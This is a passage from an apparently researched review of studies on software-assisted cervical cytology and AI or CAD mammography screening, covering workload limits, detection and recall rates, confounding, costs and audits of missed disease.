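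Some of the authors worked for Landing Cloud Medical Laboratory in Wuhan. The laboratory prepared the slides and supplied the staff for both readings, although university pathologists reviewed the results and the biopsies. The conflict-of-interest statement records only that the authors "made no disclosures". The results would be more convincing if a laboratory without ties to Landing had done the manual readings.

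### Slides that software called negative

Du, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, tested retrospectively whether software could remove normal slides before cytologists read them. The software classified 29,625 of 31,753 slides as negative, and two expert cytologists agreed on 98.27% of those. They graded the other 512 as abnormal, 496 with atypical cells of undetermined significance (ASC-US, the mildest grade) and 16 with low-grade lesions, and found no high-grade lesions.

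These results imply that for every 100,000 women screened, the software would clear about 93,300 slides, including 1,612 that the experts would call abnormal (1,562 ASC-US and 50 low-grade).

Some of these women would have CIN2+. In the Hubei programme, biopsies found CIN2+ in 5.1% of women with AI-assisted reports of ASC-US and 15.2% of those with low-grade reports. At those rates, the software would clear about 87 women with CIN2+ per 100,000. This estimate is probably too high, because the Hubei rates come from women whose slides software had flagged and whom doctors had chosen for biopsy. But the true number could still matter in a programme that finds 155 cases per 100,000.

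Missing a mild abnormality may delay diagnosis rather than prevent it. The Hubei programme asked women with ASC-US to return in 6 to 12 months and women with normal smears to return in 24 months. Women with ASC-US whose slides the software classified as normal would have waited at least a year longer to return.

The sample also favoured the software. Du and colleagues scanned 43,057 slides but excluded 6,304, or about 15%, that were not of high quality. A working laboratory would have to read such slides by hand or prepare them again. According to the abstract, the software classified "nearly 70%" of the slides as negative, but the counts in the results give 93%, so the likely saving in work is uncertain. The study compared the software with the experts' readings rather than biopsies, and one author worked for the company that made the scanner.

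### The American slide limit

US law limits the number of slides a person may read in a day. Birdsong (2012) gives the history of this limit in a presentation to the committee that advises the government on laboratory rules. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by false-negative smears from laboratories where some staff read 200 or more slides a day. Congress passed a law the following year, and regulations issued in 1993 set a maximum of 100 slides per person in 24 hours. Birdsong notes that there were no robust data to support this number.

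Imagers made it unclear what should count as a slide. Laboratories were using different counting methods, so the FDA issued a rule in 2010. CDC (2016) converts the rule into minutes, assuming an eight-hour day.

| What the reader examines | Counts as | Average time at the limit | Maximum in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes | 200 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes | 100 |
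| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes | 66 |

A slide in the last row counts as 1.5 slides because the full examination adds a whole slide to the half already counted, as CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains. If one slide in ten needs a full examination, the reader may examine 166 slides a day. The rule therefore allows her to read many more slides with an imager if she usually stops after the selected fields.

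The FDA warns that exceeding the limit makes readers less able to detect cancer and precancer. It says laboratories should treat the limit as a maximum and never as a target, and it requires supervisors to set lower limits for individual readers where necessary. When it issued the rule, it had learned that some supervisors were not doing so.

The same questions apply to Genius and its gallery of cells. Hologic (2024) also instructs supervisors to set individual limits for it. On its product page, *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System*, the company advertises that each review counts as half a slide, which would allow up to 200 reviews a day.

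New York has had a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides a day, with up to 96 for experienced readers whom the laboratory director approves. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the limit to 100 for all readers and ending these approvals, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). Laboratories would still have to assess each reader at least every six months, or every three months during the first year with a semi-automated device.

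### Whether faster readers miss more

Elsheikh (2012), presenting for a cytology task force to the same advisory committee, argued that imagers' most striking effect was higher productivity, although many studies had also reported higher sensitivity. A laboratory can use the time saved to have readers examine more slides or examine each one more carefully. If it only raises their quotas, it may lose some of the accuracy that the software could have added.

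There is less direct evidence that speed causes missed disease than the strict rules might suggest. Bao and colleagues suggest that reading more than 35 slides a day may have made the cytologists in Hubei less vigilant, citing a study by Ellis, Renshaw and Dudding of manual readers' workload and sensitivity. Thirty-five slides a day is about a third of the American limit and slightly below the 40–42 that MAVARIC's readers completed manually.

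However, Bao and colleagues' review of the 23 women with CIN2+ whose slides the cytologists had called normal suggests another cause. When two cytologists re-examined the slides, both called 15 of them normal. Of the 23 slides, 22 had fewer than three relevant cells. These cases would have been hard to find at any reading speed, so a lower workload might have prevented only some of the misses.

Comparing fast and slow readers in the same laboratory would also be inconclusive, because the fast readers may be more experienced and laboratories tend to give difficult slides to particular people.

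### Genius compared with the older imager

*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* compares Genius with the ThinPrep Imaging System at ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas. Two pairs of readers, each consisting of a cytologist and a pathologist, examined 1,500 consecutive cases once with each system, at least two weeks apart. The investigators compared both results with the laboratory's original diagnosis.

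| | Genius | ThinPrep Imaging System |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time per case | 70.1 seconds | 138.0 seconds |
| Agreement on abnormal cases | 74 of 87 (85.1%) | 66 of 87 (75.9%) |
| Agreement on negative cases | 92.0% | 96.1% |
| Cases called abnormal | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Cases sent to a pathologist | 247 | 153 |

Genius halved review time, even though cytologists sent more cases to a pathologist. It also reduced the time staff spent handling glass slides from about five hours a day to one. Agreement on abnormal cases did not differ significantly (p = 0.126), but agreement on negative cases was significantly lower. The investigators suggest that this was partly because the readers were new to the system.

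The original diagnoses came from a laboratory that used the older imager, which may have favoured that system. An abnormality found with Genius but missed by the laboratory would count as a false alarm, and the study had no biopsies to settle such cases. Only six of the original diagnoses were ASC-H or high-grade lesions, too few to show whether faster reading affected the detection of serious disease. Two of the eight authors worked for Hologic.

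*Papanicolaou test interpretation utilizing the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, by Doxtader, Ooms and colleagues, compared Genius with manual reading. Three cytologists read 596 cases both ways, four weeks apart. Both methods agreed with the original diagnosis in 97% of cases. Genius was more sensitive for high-grade disease (100% compared with 86%) but less specific (93% compared with 98%). It cut average review time from 485 to 194.5 seconds.

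Half of these cases were originally abnormal, compared with about 6% at ProPath. That may partly explain why reading with Genius took almost three times as long as in Dallas, since abnormal slides take more thought to read. The mix of cases also makes the specificities hard to apply to screening. Slides with low-grade changes are easier to mistake for high-grade disease than normal slides are, and the test set contained a much higher proportion of them than a laboratory would normally see. Two of this study's authors also worked for Hologic.

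### Genius in routine use

ProPath began using Genius routinely in August 2024. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* compares results from before and after the change, across 512,177 cases. The average number of cases per cytologist per day rose 27%, from 74.5 to 94.7. The laboratory read about the same number of cases a day with an average of 8.1 cytologists instead of 10.4. The average time from a sample's arrival to a negative report fell from 79 to 65 hours.

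The study also reports an average increase of 53.5% for eight cytologists who worked steadily through both periods, but individual changes varied widely. Daily output rose by 5% to 17% for the four more experienced cytologists and roughly doubled, from an average of 56 cases to 109, for the other four, whose data began only in January 2024. These newer four may have been getting faster anyway as they gained experience, so the software may not account for all of their increase. The experienced four had other duties, including manual quality checks, which may have hidden some of their gains with Genius.

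Reports of ASC-US or worse rose from 4.9% to 6.4% of cases, and most of the increase was in ASC-US. Reports of ASC-H or worse rose only from 0.51% to 0.57%. The investigators interpret the shift as improved detection, but without biopsy results they can't distinguish improved detection from a greater readiness to call minor changes abnormal. Pathologists also had 37% more cases to review each day, though fewer pathologists were needed because each reviewed more cases.

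The rate of abnormal reports was much lower than the 10.0% in the earlier test, which fits the suggestion that readers would overcall less as they got used to the system. The difference also shows why a laboratory should not base its staffing or referral estimates on a short trial of new software.

The timing results suggest that the slide limit could matter more with Genius than it did with older imagers. Cytologists in the ProPath test averaged 65 seconds per case. At that speed, a reader could examine more than 400 cases in eight hours, twice the maximum even if each case counts as half a slide. The eight steady cytologists averaged about 110 cases a day, so their laboratory could increase workloads considerably without exceeding the limit. The limit alone therefore doesn't ensure that readers work at speeds at which their accuracy has been measured.

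### Reading smears after an HPV test

Most of these studies come from programmes or laboratories that do not limit smear reading to women with HPV.

In *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening*, Rebolj, Mathews and Denton (2022) studied the effect of HPV-first screening in six English laboratories. For 931,539 women, staff read the smear first, without knowing the HPV result. Another 403,269 women had an HPV test first, and the same staff read smears only from the 48,380 (12%) who tested positive. Doctors eventually found CIN2+ in 19% of these HPV-positive women.

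| | Smear first | HPV test first |
|---|---|---|
| Women sent directly to colposcopy for an abnormal smear | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| CIN2+ found after direct referral, per 1,000 women | 14.5 | 16.4 |

Readers who knew that a woman had HPV were more likely to call her smear abnormal. After adjustment for age, laboratory and deprivation, the odds of a direct referral were 16% higher, and the odds of finding CIN2+ after a direct referral were 17% higher. The share of colposcopies that found CIN2+ did not fall, so the extra referrals led to a CIN2+ diagnosis about as often as the others. In this study, unlike the ThinPrep study in Pittsburgh, the increase in abnormal reports came with a clear increase in confirmed disease.

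Knowing the HPV result can also help readers avoid false alarms. Among women aged 50 to 64 with a high-grade smear, colposcopy found CIN2+ in 83% when readers knew the result and 71% when they did not. Rebolj and colleagues think this may be because changes caused by ageing can look like precancer, and the HPV result helps readers tell them apart.

Four of the six laboratories tended to report more abnormalities when they knew the HPV result. The other two showed a smaller increase, and the investigators could not explain the difference. A laboratory that introduces software and HPV-first screening together would therefore have trouble telling which had changed its results.

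A negative smear also has different consequences when the woman has HPV. In the English pilot, the first smear after a positive HPV test missed 28% of the CIN2+. The programme tested HPV-positive women with negative smears again after 12 months, and at 24 months if necessary, instead of waiting the routine three or five years. Most missed disease could therefore still be found relatively soon, but about 15% of the women due for these repeat tests did not attend one or both.

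HPV-first screening should weaken the prevalence effect, but it also makes it riskier for software to clear slides without human review. If software removes the same share of slides as in ordinary screening, those slides will probably contain more disease. FocalPoint's results for non-routine samples in MAVARIC are consistent with this.

### When automation pays

The Netherlands has tested for HPV first since 2017, and since July 2023 its laboratories have read 10–20% of smears with the ThinPrep Imaging System. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer model to estimate when the system would be better value than manual reading. The model simulates the lives of 10 million women born in 1992, including HPV infections, precancers that heal or progress, and screening every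 five or ten years.

Olthof and colleagues varied three assumptions about the imager. The cost per test was the same as for manual reading or up to €10 lower, because staff would spend less time on each slide. The probability of detecting CIN1 ranged from 10% lower to 10% higher, and the probability of detecting CIN3 ranged from the same to 4% higher. Combining these assumptions gave 198 scenarios.

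| Saving per test | When the imager is better value than manual reading |
|---|---|
| None | Only if it does not detect more CIN1 |
| €2 | Unless it detects at least 4% more CIN1 |
| €4 | Unless it detects at least 6% more CIN1 |
| €6 or more | In every scenario |

The results use quality-adjusted life years, which count both length and quality of life. CIN1 matters so much because it rarely needs treatment, but finding it leads to colposcopies that cost money and worry women. Detecting more CIN3 made little difference because manual reading is already assumed to find 96% of the CIN3 that a smear can reveal. Another 12% of lesions are assumed to be impossible to find with a smear.

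The differences are small in absolute terms. Compared with no screening, the manual programme costs €209 per woman over her lifetime and gains 2,288 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 women. With the imager, the programme costs between €9 less and €3 more per woman and gains between 10 fewer and 6 more quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 women. Olthof and colleagues attribute some of the variation in life years to random fluctuations in the simulation.

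The imager is likely to be cost-effective according to the model, but every scenario assumes that it detects at least as much CIN3 as manual reading. In MAVARIC, its sensitivity for CIN3 or worse was 0.95 relative to manual reading. The model therefore shows when automation is cost-effective provided that it misses no additional serious disease, and a laboratory would first have to establish this for its own readers and software.

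The saving per test is also uncertain. Olthof and colleagues based it on studies in which the imager cut reading time by 37.5–55%. They estimated that buying the system would cost about as much as employing one person full-time for a year. They excluded this cost because Dutch laboratories lease their equipment, and they expected the new lease to cost about the same as the old one. MAVARIC included equipment costs and found that automation saved less than 50 pence per slide at 2007 prices. With a saving that small, the Dutch model would favour the imager only if it increased CIN1 detection little or not at all.

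HPV-first screening makes it harder to recover the cost of a scanner. In the English pilot, only 12% of women needed a smear reading, so a laboratory would have to serve about eight times as many women to keep its scanner as busy as before. A large regional laboratory might manage this, but a small one could end up paying for a scanner that sits idle for much of the day.

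## Results from working mammography services

American clinics adopted CAD for mammograms mostly after insurers began to pay for it. The FDA approved the CAD system ImageChecker in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in women covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans.

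### Payment for CAD in the United States

Congress extended Medicare coverage to CAD in a law passed in 2000. From April 2001, clinics received an extra $15 for technology that converted film mammograms to digital form, as CAD then did, according to *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary for device makers. Medicare paid $17.14 for CAD in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

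A study by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues, described in Health Imaging's *AIM*, found that CAD use among women aged 68 to 89 rose from 4.8% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. Fenton and colleagues attribute the rapid uptake partly to manufacturers, who lobbied Congress for coverage. Members of Congress may also have wanted to avoid seeming to deny women an advance in cancer screening. Congress had been without its own office to assess medical evidence independently since 1995.

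When clinics adopted CAD, much of the evidence for it came from tests on selected mammograms rather than from ordinary screening. Medicare later reduced its payment to about $7 per examination, but many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year in total.

### Seven facilities before and after CAD

*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) describes a large study of CAD in ordinary American practice that Fenton and colleagues published in 2007. They linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states to records of cancer diagnoses. Seven of the facilities introduced ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002.

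| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| DCIS | 1.17 | 1.57 |

With CAD, the facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 mammograms and found cancers at almost the same rate. Sensitivity rose by more than the detection rate did because slightly fewer of the women had cancer in the period with CAD. Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD, so the rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

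Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer detected. They evidently treated the rise in sensitivity as real, since the detection rates in the table would give about 600 recalls for each extra cancer. In an editorial described by Health Imaging, Karla Kerlikowske used pooled results from several studies to estimate that CAD would find 50 more cancers and produce 1,190 more false positives per 100,000 women. That is about 24 false positives for each extra cancer, a much lower figure than Fenton's.

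### What CAD's defenders replied

Ridley reports several replies from radiologists and from Hologic, which by then owned the maker of ImageChecker. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist, pointed out that the radiologists using CAD had less experience, and that women at the other facilities were older and had denser breasts. Such differences cause confounding, where something other than CAD affects one group's results more than the other's.

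This objection weakens the comparison across all 43 facilities, in which the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. It applies less to the table, which compares the same seven facilities at different times. Their patients and radiologists changed little between those times, but other changes in how the facilities worked could have affected the results.

Destounis also argued that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months hardly changed the results, and that the effects did not fade over time.

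Stephen Feig, a radiology professor, considered the extra DCIS cases a benefit because he expected most to become invasive. Fenton replied that many might never cause harm, and that later mammograms might find others at an early invasive stage without CAD. The study could not settle this disagreement because it had no data on how these cancers would have progressed without treatment.

Tommy Cupples, who had studied CAD himself, objected that the investigators had not measured the size and stage of the cancers. Fenton and colleagues measured both in a second study, published in 2011, of more than 1.6 million film mammograms. CAD did not improve the detection rate, or the size, stage or lymph node status of invasive cancers. But in their later study of women on Medicare, CAD was associated with earlier-stage diagnosis of invasive cancer, more diagnoses of DCIS and more tests in women without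 cancer. CAD might therefore still lead to earlier diagnosis in some groups of women.

In *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Yee reports a further objection to the 2011 study from Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, who said its data, from 1998 to 2006, were too old to represent then-current software. Yee also mentions a 2008 study by Matthew Gromet of 231,221 mammograms, in which CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls.

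Others blamed the way radiologists used the software. Carl D'Orsi, who co-wrote the 2007 study and held shares in ImageChecker's maker, told Ridley that radiologists must use the software as designed, after first doing a full reading themselves. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Yee that radiologists might have become complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marks less reliably than calcifications. Using the software properly might have improved the results, but a clinic's results depend on how its radiologists use it in practice.

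### Digital mammograms and newer software

Lehman and colleagues (2015) could answer several of these objections because they studied only digital mammograms, taken between 2003 and 2009. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
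| Women recalled | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 examinations | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 examinations | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. The results did not change when the investigators left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience with the software probably does not explain them.

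Unlike radiologists at the seven facilities in the earlier study, those in this one did not recall more women when they used CAD, possibly because they had learned to dismiss its marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD increased sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, then for every 1,000 women screened a radiologist would find about one extra cancer and have to reject between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

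The investigators also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), so the odds of recalling a woman who had cancer were about half as high with CAD.

Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between the women or clinics. Some of these radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without it. Across the whole study, 73.0% of examinations with CAD followed a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 57.5% of examinations without CAD. A recent mammogram tends to lower sensitivity, because the previous reading has already found many of the easier cancers. The analysis adjusted for this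 interval, but the investigators could not rule out that CAD was used more often for difficult mammograms.

The confidence interval for the odds ratio also nearly reaches 1, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The result is still consistent with the experiments in which readers missed more cancers that the software had not marked. Lehman and colleagues conclude that insurers were paying for a technology with no established benefit to women. In an editorial published with the study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering computer-aided detection, according to Medical Xpress' *Researcher advocates ending Medicare coverage of controversial mammography tool* (2015).

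### A safety net in the German programme

PRAIM, a German study, tested deep-learning software that shows readers far fewer marks. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women aged 50–69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination, and a consensus conference follows if either suspects cancer.

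The software, Vara MG, used one threshold to tag the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal". It used another to select the most suspicious 1.5% for a safety net, and left the rest unclassified. Radiologists saw the normal tags in their worklist before reading the mammograms. Safety-net alerts, which pointed to the suspicious area, appeared only in the software's own viewer, after a radiologist had called the mammogram normal.

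Eisemann and colleagues assigned an examination to the AI group if at least one of its readers used the AI-supported viewer. The group had 260,739 women. For 59% of them, only one reader used the viewer, so the group's results come from a mixture of assisted and unassisted reading.

| Safety net in the AI group | Women |
|---|---|
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
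| A radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert for about one woman in 117, and there were about 11 alerts for each cancer. This is much less to review than the thousands of marks per extra cancer that Lehman and colleagues calculated for older CAD.

Radiologists would probably have found some of these 204 cancers without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have missed them. According to the published dataset of the same title, an alert counts as accepted if any of a woman's readers accepted it. The other reader may already have suspected cancer, in which case the woman would have gone to the consensus conference anyway.

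More than half of the alerts did not change a radiologist's mind, and the conference did not recall 536 of the women whose alerts radiologists had accepted. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out how many of these decisions were right.

Radiologists can also catch cancers that the software misses. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, including a visible mass that both readers considered suspicious. They recalled 1,905 women to find these 20 cancers, or about 95 women per cancer.

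In the control group, where no reader used the software's viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 among the examinations rated normal in the AI group. The normal tag may have made radiologists less likely to notice or act on a cancer, as would be expected from the experiments with unmarked cancers. But the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists could choose which viewer to use for each examination, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed.

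### How the choice of viewer affected the results

Because the worklist showed which examinations were tagged normal, some radiologists read all of those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They did this because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images together, and because they found consensus conferences easier when everyone had made their annotations in the same program.

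As a result, the AI group contained a larger share of examinations that were unlikely to show cancer, so a simple comparison of detection rates understates the software's effectiveness. The following rates are unadjusted and come from the published counts.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations rated normal by the software | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, rated normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
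| Cancers detected per 1,000, all others | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000, overall | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, rated normal | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Recalls per 1,000, all others | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Recalls per 1,000, overall | 44.5 | 38.4 |

While still collecting data, the investigators learned about this behaviour from radiologists and had to change their analysis plan. They adjusted for the software's rating (normal or not) and the particular set of radiologists who read the mammogram. For each combination of the two, they estimated a propensity score, the probability that an examination would end up in the AI group.

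They then used overlap weighting, which counts each examination in proportion to the probability that it would have been in the other group. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of their 100 normal-tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 a weight of 0.9, so the pair contributes a total weight of 9 to each group. A pair who used the viewer for 50 of 100 examinations would contribute 25 to each group. A pair who always used it would contribute almost nothing, because they would have no unaided readings for comparison.

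With this adjustment, the model estimates that screening detects 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The unadjusted increase was about 8%.

The unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 without), but the model-adjusted estimate was lower (37.4 compared with 38.3). This 2.5% reduction is compatible with no difference (6.5% fewer recalls to 1.7% more).

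Adjusting for the software's ratings can't explain this reversal, because it widens the gap. If both groups had the same share of normal-rated examinations and the recall rates in the table, the AI group would have about 47 recalls per 1,000 and the control group about 36. The reversal therefore depends on adjusting for the radiologists. Those who tend to recall many women evidently used the AI viewer more often than those who recall few, so the AI group's higher recall rate disappears in a comparison of the same radiologists with and without the viewer.

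Adjusting for the ratings alone would also give a larger increase in detection, about 23%. Adjusting for the radiologists lowers the increase to 17.6%, which suggests that those who used the AI viewer most also tended to find more cancers.

This adjustment works only if the software's rating and the set of radiologists capture the important differences between the groups. The "not normal" category is broad, ranging from slightly unusual mammograms to obvious cancers. In the AI group, 3.7% of examinations in this category were suspicious enough for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Some of the modelled increase in detection could therefore come from differences between the women in the two groups.

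The increase remained 17.6% when Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist. When they tested a placebo in place of the software, the estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%), as it should be. These checks make an error in the calculations less likely, but an unrecorded reason for choosing the viewer could still have affected the result.

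Vara, the software's developer, funded the study and took part in its design, interpretation and writing. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five were participating radiologists who were Vara customers. The investigators published the anonymised data and analysis code, so others can test different adjustments. Random allocation, as in MASAI, would have avoided the need for such adjustments.

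### The extra cancers

The increase was much larger for in situ cancers than for invasive ones.

| Modelled detection per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |
| Invasive cancer | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| Invasive, grade I | 1.2 | 0.9 | +30.0% (+0.7% to +67.9%) |
| Invasive, grade II | 3.1 | 2.8 | +9.8% (−6.0% to +28.2%) |
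| Invasive, grade III | 0.6 | 0.8 | −28.7% (−48.4% to −1.4%) |

About 60% of the additional cancers (0.6 of 1 per 1,000 women) were DCIS, which raises the same question of overdiagnosis as in MASAI. Unlike MASAI's, these results do not break DCIS down by grade. Fenton and Lehman also found more DCIS with older CAD, but no clear increase in invasive cancer.

The decrease in grade III cancers, the most dangerous kind, is odd because a safety net should not cause radiologists to find fewer of them at the same screening visit. Chance is a plausible explanation, since the study tested many outcomes and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The groups may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture, or in how completely doctors recorded the grade. The grade was missing for 5.1% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 1.8% in the control group.

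When they published, Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, which they considered essential for learning whether the extra detections prevent later disease. They still called for urgent efforts to include AI in screening guidelines, a stronger recommendation than detection rates alone can support.

### Reading times and unread mammograms

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those selected for the safety net. The investigators could not measure reading times in the control group, so these figures don't show how much time the software saved. Mammograms tagged as normal are probably easier to read, and radiologists would have read many of them quickly without a tag.

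The tag may also have made radiologists faster, because the viewer let them go through the normal-tagged examinations one after another and they knew that the software had rated cancer as unlikely. They could have spent the time saved on more difficult mammograms, but faster reading may also have contributed to the lower number of cancers found among the normal-tagged examinations.

In PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram, including those the software tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a service in which nobody reads those mammograms. They removed the recalls and cancer detections among them from the AI group's results and repeated the analysis.

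| Per 1,000 women | AI, all mammograms read | AI, normal-tagged unread | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| Consensus conferences | 112.7 | 89.5 | 111.1 |

In the simulation, which left mammograms tagged as normal unread, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall was now 15.0% lower. In the unadjusted data, the simulated service misses 20 of the 1,679 detected cancers and avoids 1,905 of the 11,603 recalls. The true number of missed cancers would be higher if the normal tags made radiologists overlook some. But even at the control group's detection rate, it would be only about 36, or 2% of the cancers detected.

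The software would remove 56.7% of readings across the study, but it would save a smaller share of reading time because the removed readings are quicker than the rest. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on a normal-tagged examination and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, leaving the normal-tagged examinations unread (59.4% of the group's total) would save about 46% of the group's reading time.

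The simulation also assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining mammograms as before. Without the examinations tagged as normal, about 16 in 1,000 of those they read would lead to a cancer diagnosis, instead of 6. The prevalence effect could therefore change both detection and recall. A service would also have to keep the software's threshold at the right level, since no radiologist would notice if the software began to classify cancers as normal.

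### Denmark before and after AI

A Danish programme reduced the number of readings after it introduced AI. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024) compared women aged 50 to 69 screened before and after the change. According to HealthDay (2024), the earlier group had 60,751 women, screened between October 2020 and 17 November 2021, and the later group had 58,246, screened over the next 11 months.

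Software sorted the mammograms and gave radiologists decision support. The radiologists' workload fell by about a third, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. EMJ (2024) reports that the programme also detected more cancers and did fewer unnecessary follow-up tests. Lauritzen told RSNA that every measure of screening performance improved except the share of cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which showed no evidence of change.

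The date of screening determined whether radiologists in this programme used AI, whereas radiologists in PRAIM could decide for each mammogram. Assigning groups by date avoids confounding by the reader's choice of viewer, but other changes over time could have affected the results, as in the before-and-after studies of cytology laboratories.

The service appears to have been changing. The first period fell within the Covid-19 pandemic, and the study includes about 147 women per day from it, compared with 174 per day from the next. If delays had lengthened the time since some women's last mammogram, more of them might have had a detectable cancer when they were screened, with or without AI. Delays would not explain why unnecessary tests also fell.

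Lauritzen and colleagues say that the results depend on the reading protocol, the radiologists and how they interact with the software. Their software did not use a woman's earlier mammograms, whereas the German software did when they were available. Radiologists normally compare new images with old ones, so adding earlier mammograms could improve the Danish system.

As in Germany, the early results could not show whether the additional detections would reduce interval cancers. Lauritzen told RSNA that researchers still needed to study long-term outcomes and make sure overdiagnosis did not increase. According to EMJ, his team planned to follow the women for two years and measure separately the effects of sorting the mammograms, supporting radiologists' decisions and using earlier images. Separate measurements would help a programme that wants to adopt only one of these uses.

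## Audits of missed disease and the checks that programmes and laws require

When screening misses a woman's disease, she receives a normal result, and the programme learns of the miss only if a symptom or a later test leads to a diagnosis. Staff can then review her earlier mammogram or slide for signs of the disease. These audits can show why screening missed the disease, but they happen months or years after the original reading. Programmes therefore also recheck some normal results soon after the reading.

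### Reviews of earlier mammograms and slides

In Norway, where the cancer registry runs breast screening, radiologists compare the screening mammograms of women who developed interval cancers with the images taken at diagnosis. They call a case a false negative if the screening mammogram shows an obvious abnormality where the cancer appeared, and a true negative if it shows nothing that warranted recall. They class cases in between as "minimal signs", either significant (subtle, and not necessarily enough for recall) or non-specific (recall unlikely).

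*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 46 interval cancers from Bergen. Three radiologists classified 8 as false negatives, 10 as significant minimal signs, 9 as non-specific signs and 19 as true negatives. They knew where each cancer was, so hindsight may have led them to place too many cancers in the first two groups. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share of false negatives ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on how the cancers were reviewed.

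American clinics have to review a woman's earlier mammograms when they learn that she has breast cancer, but they may never hear about a woman whose cancer was diagnosed elsewhere. The federal rules for cytology are more specific, requiring a laboratory that finds a high-grade lesion or cancer to review any negative slides it still holds from that woman's previous five years.

If software selected what the reader saw, the laboratory needs the selected fields or gallery as well as the slide to audit a missed case. The slide can show that abnormal cells were present, but not whether the software showed them to the reader. MAVARIC's reviewers could not classify some misses because they could no longer access the fields on the FocalPoint machine.

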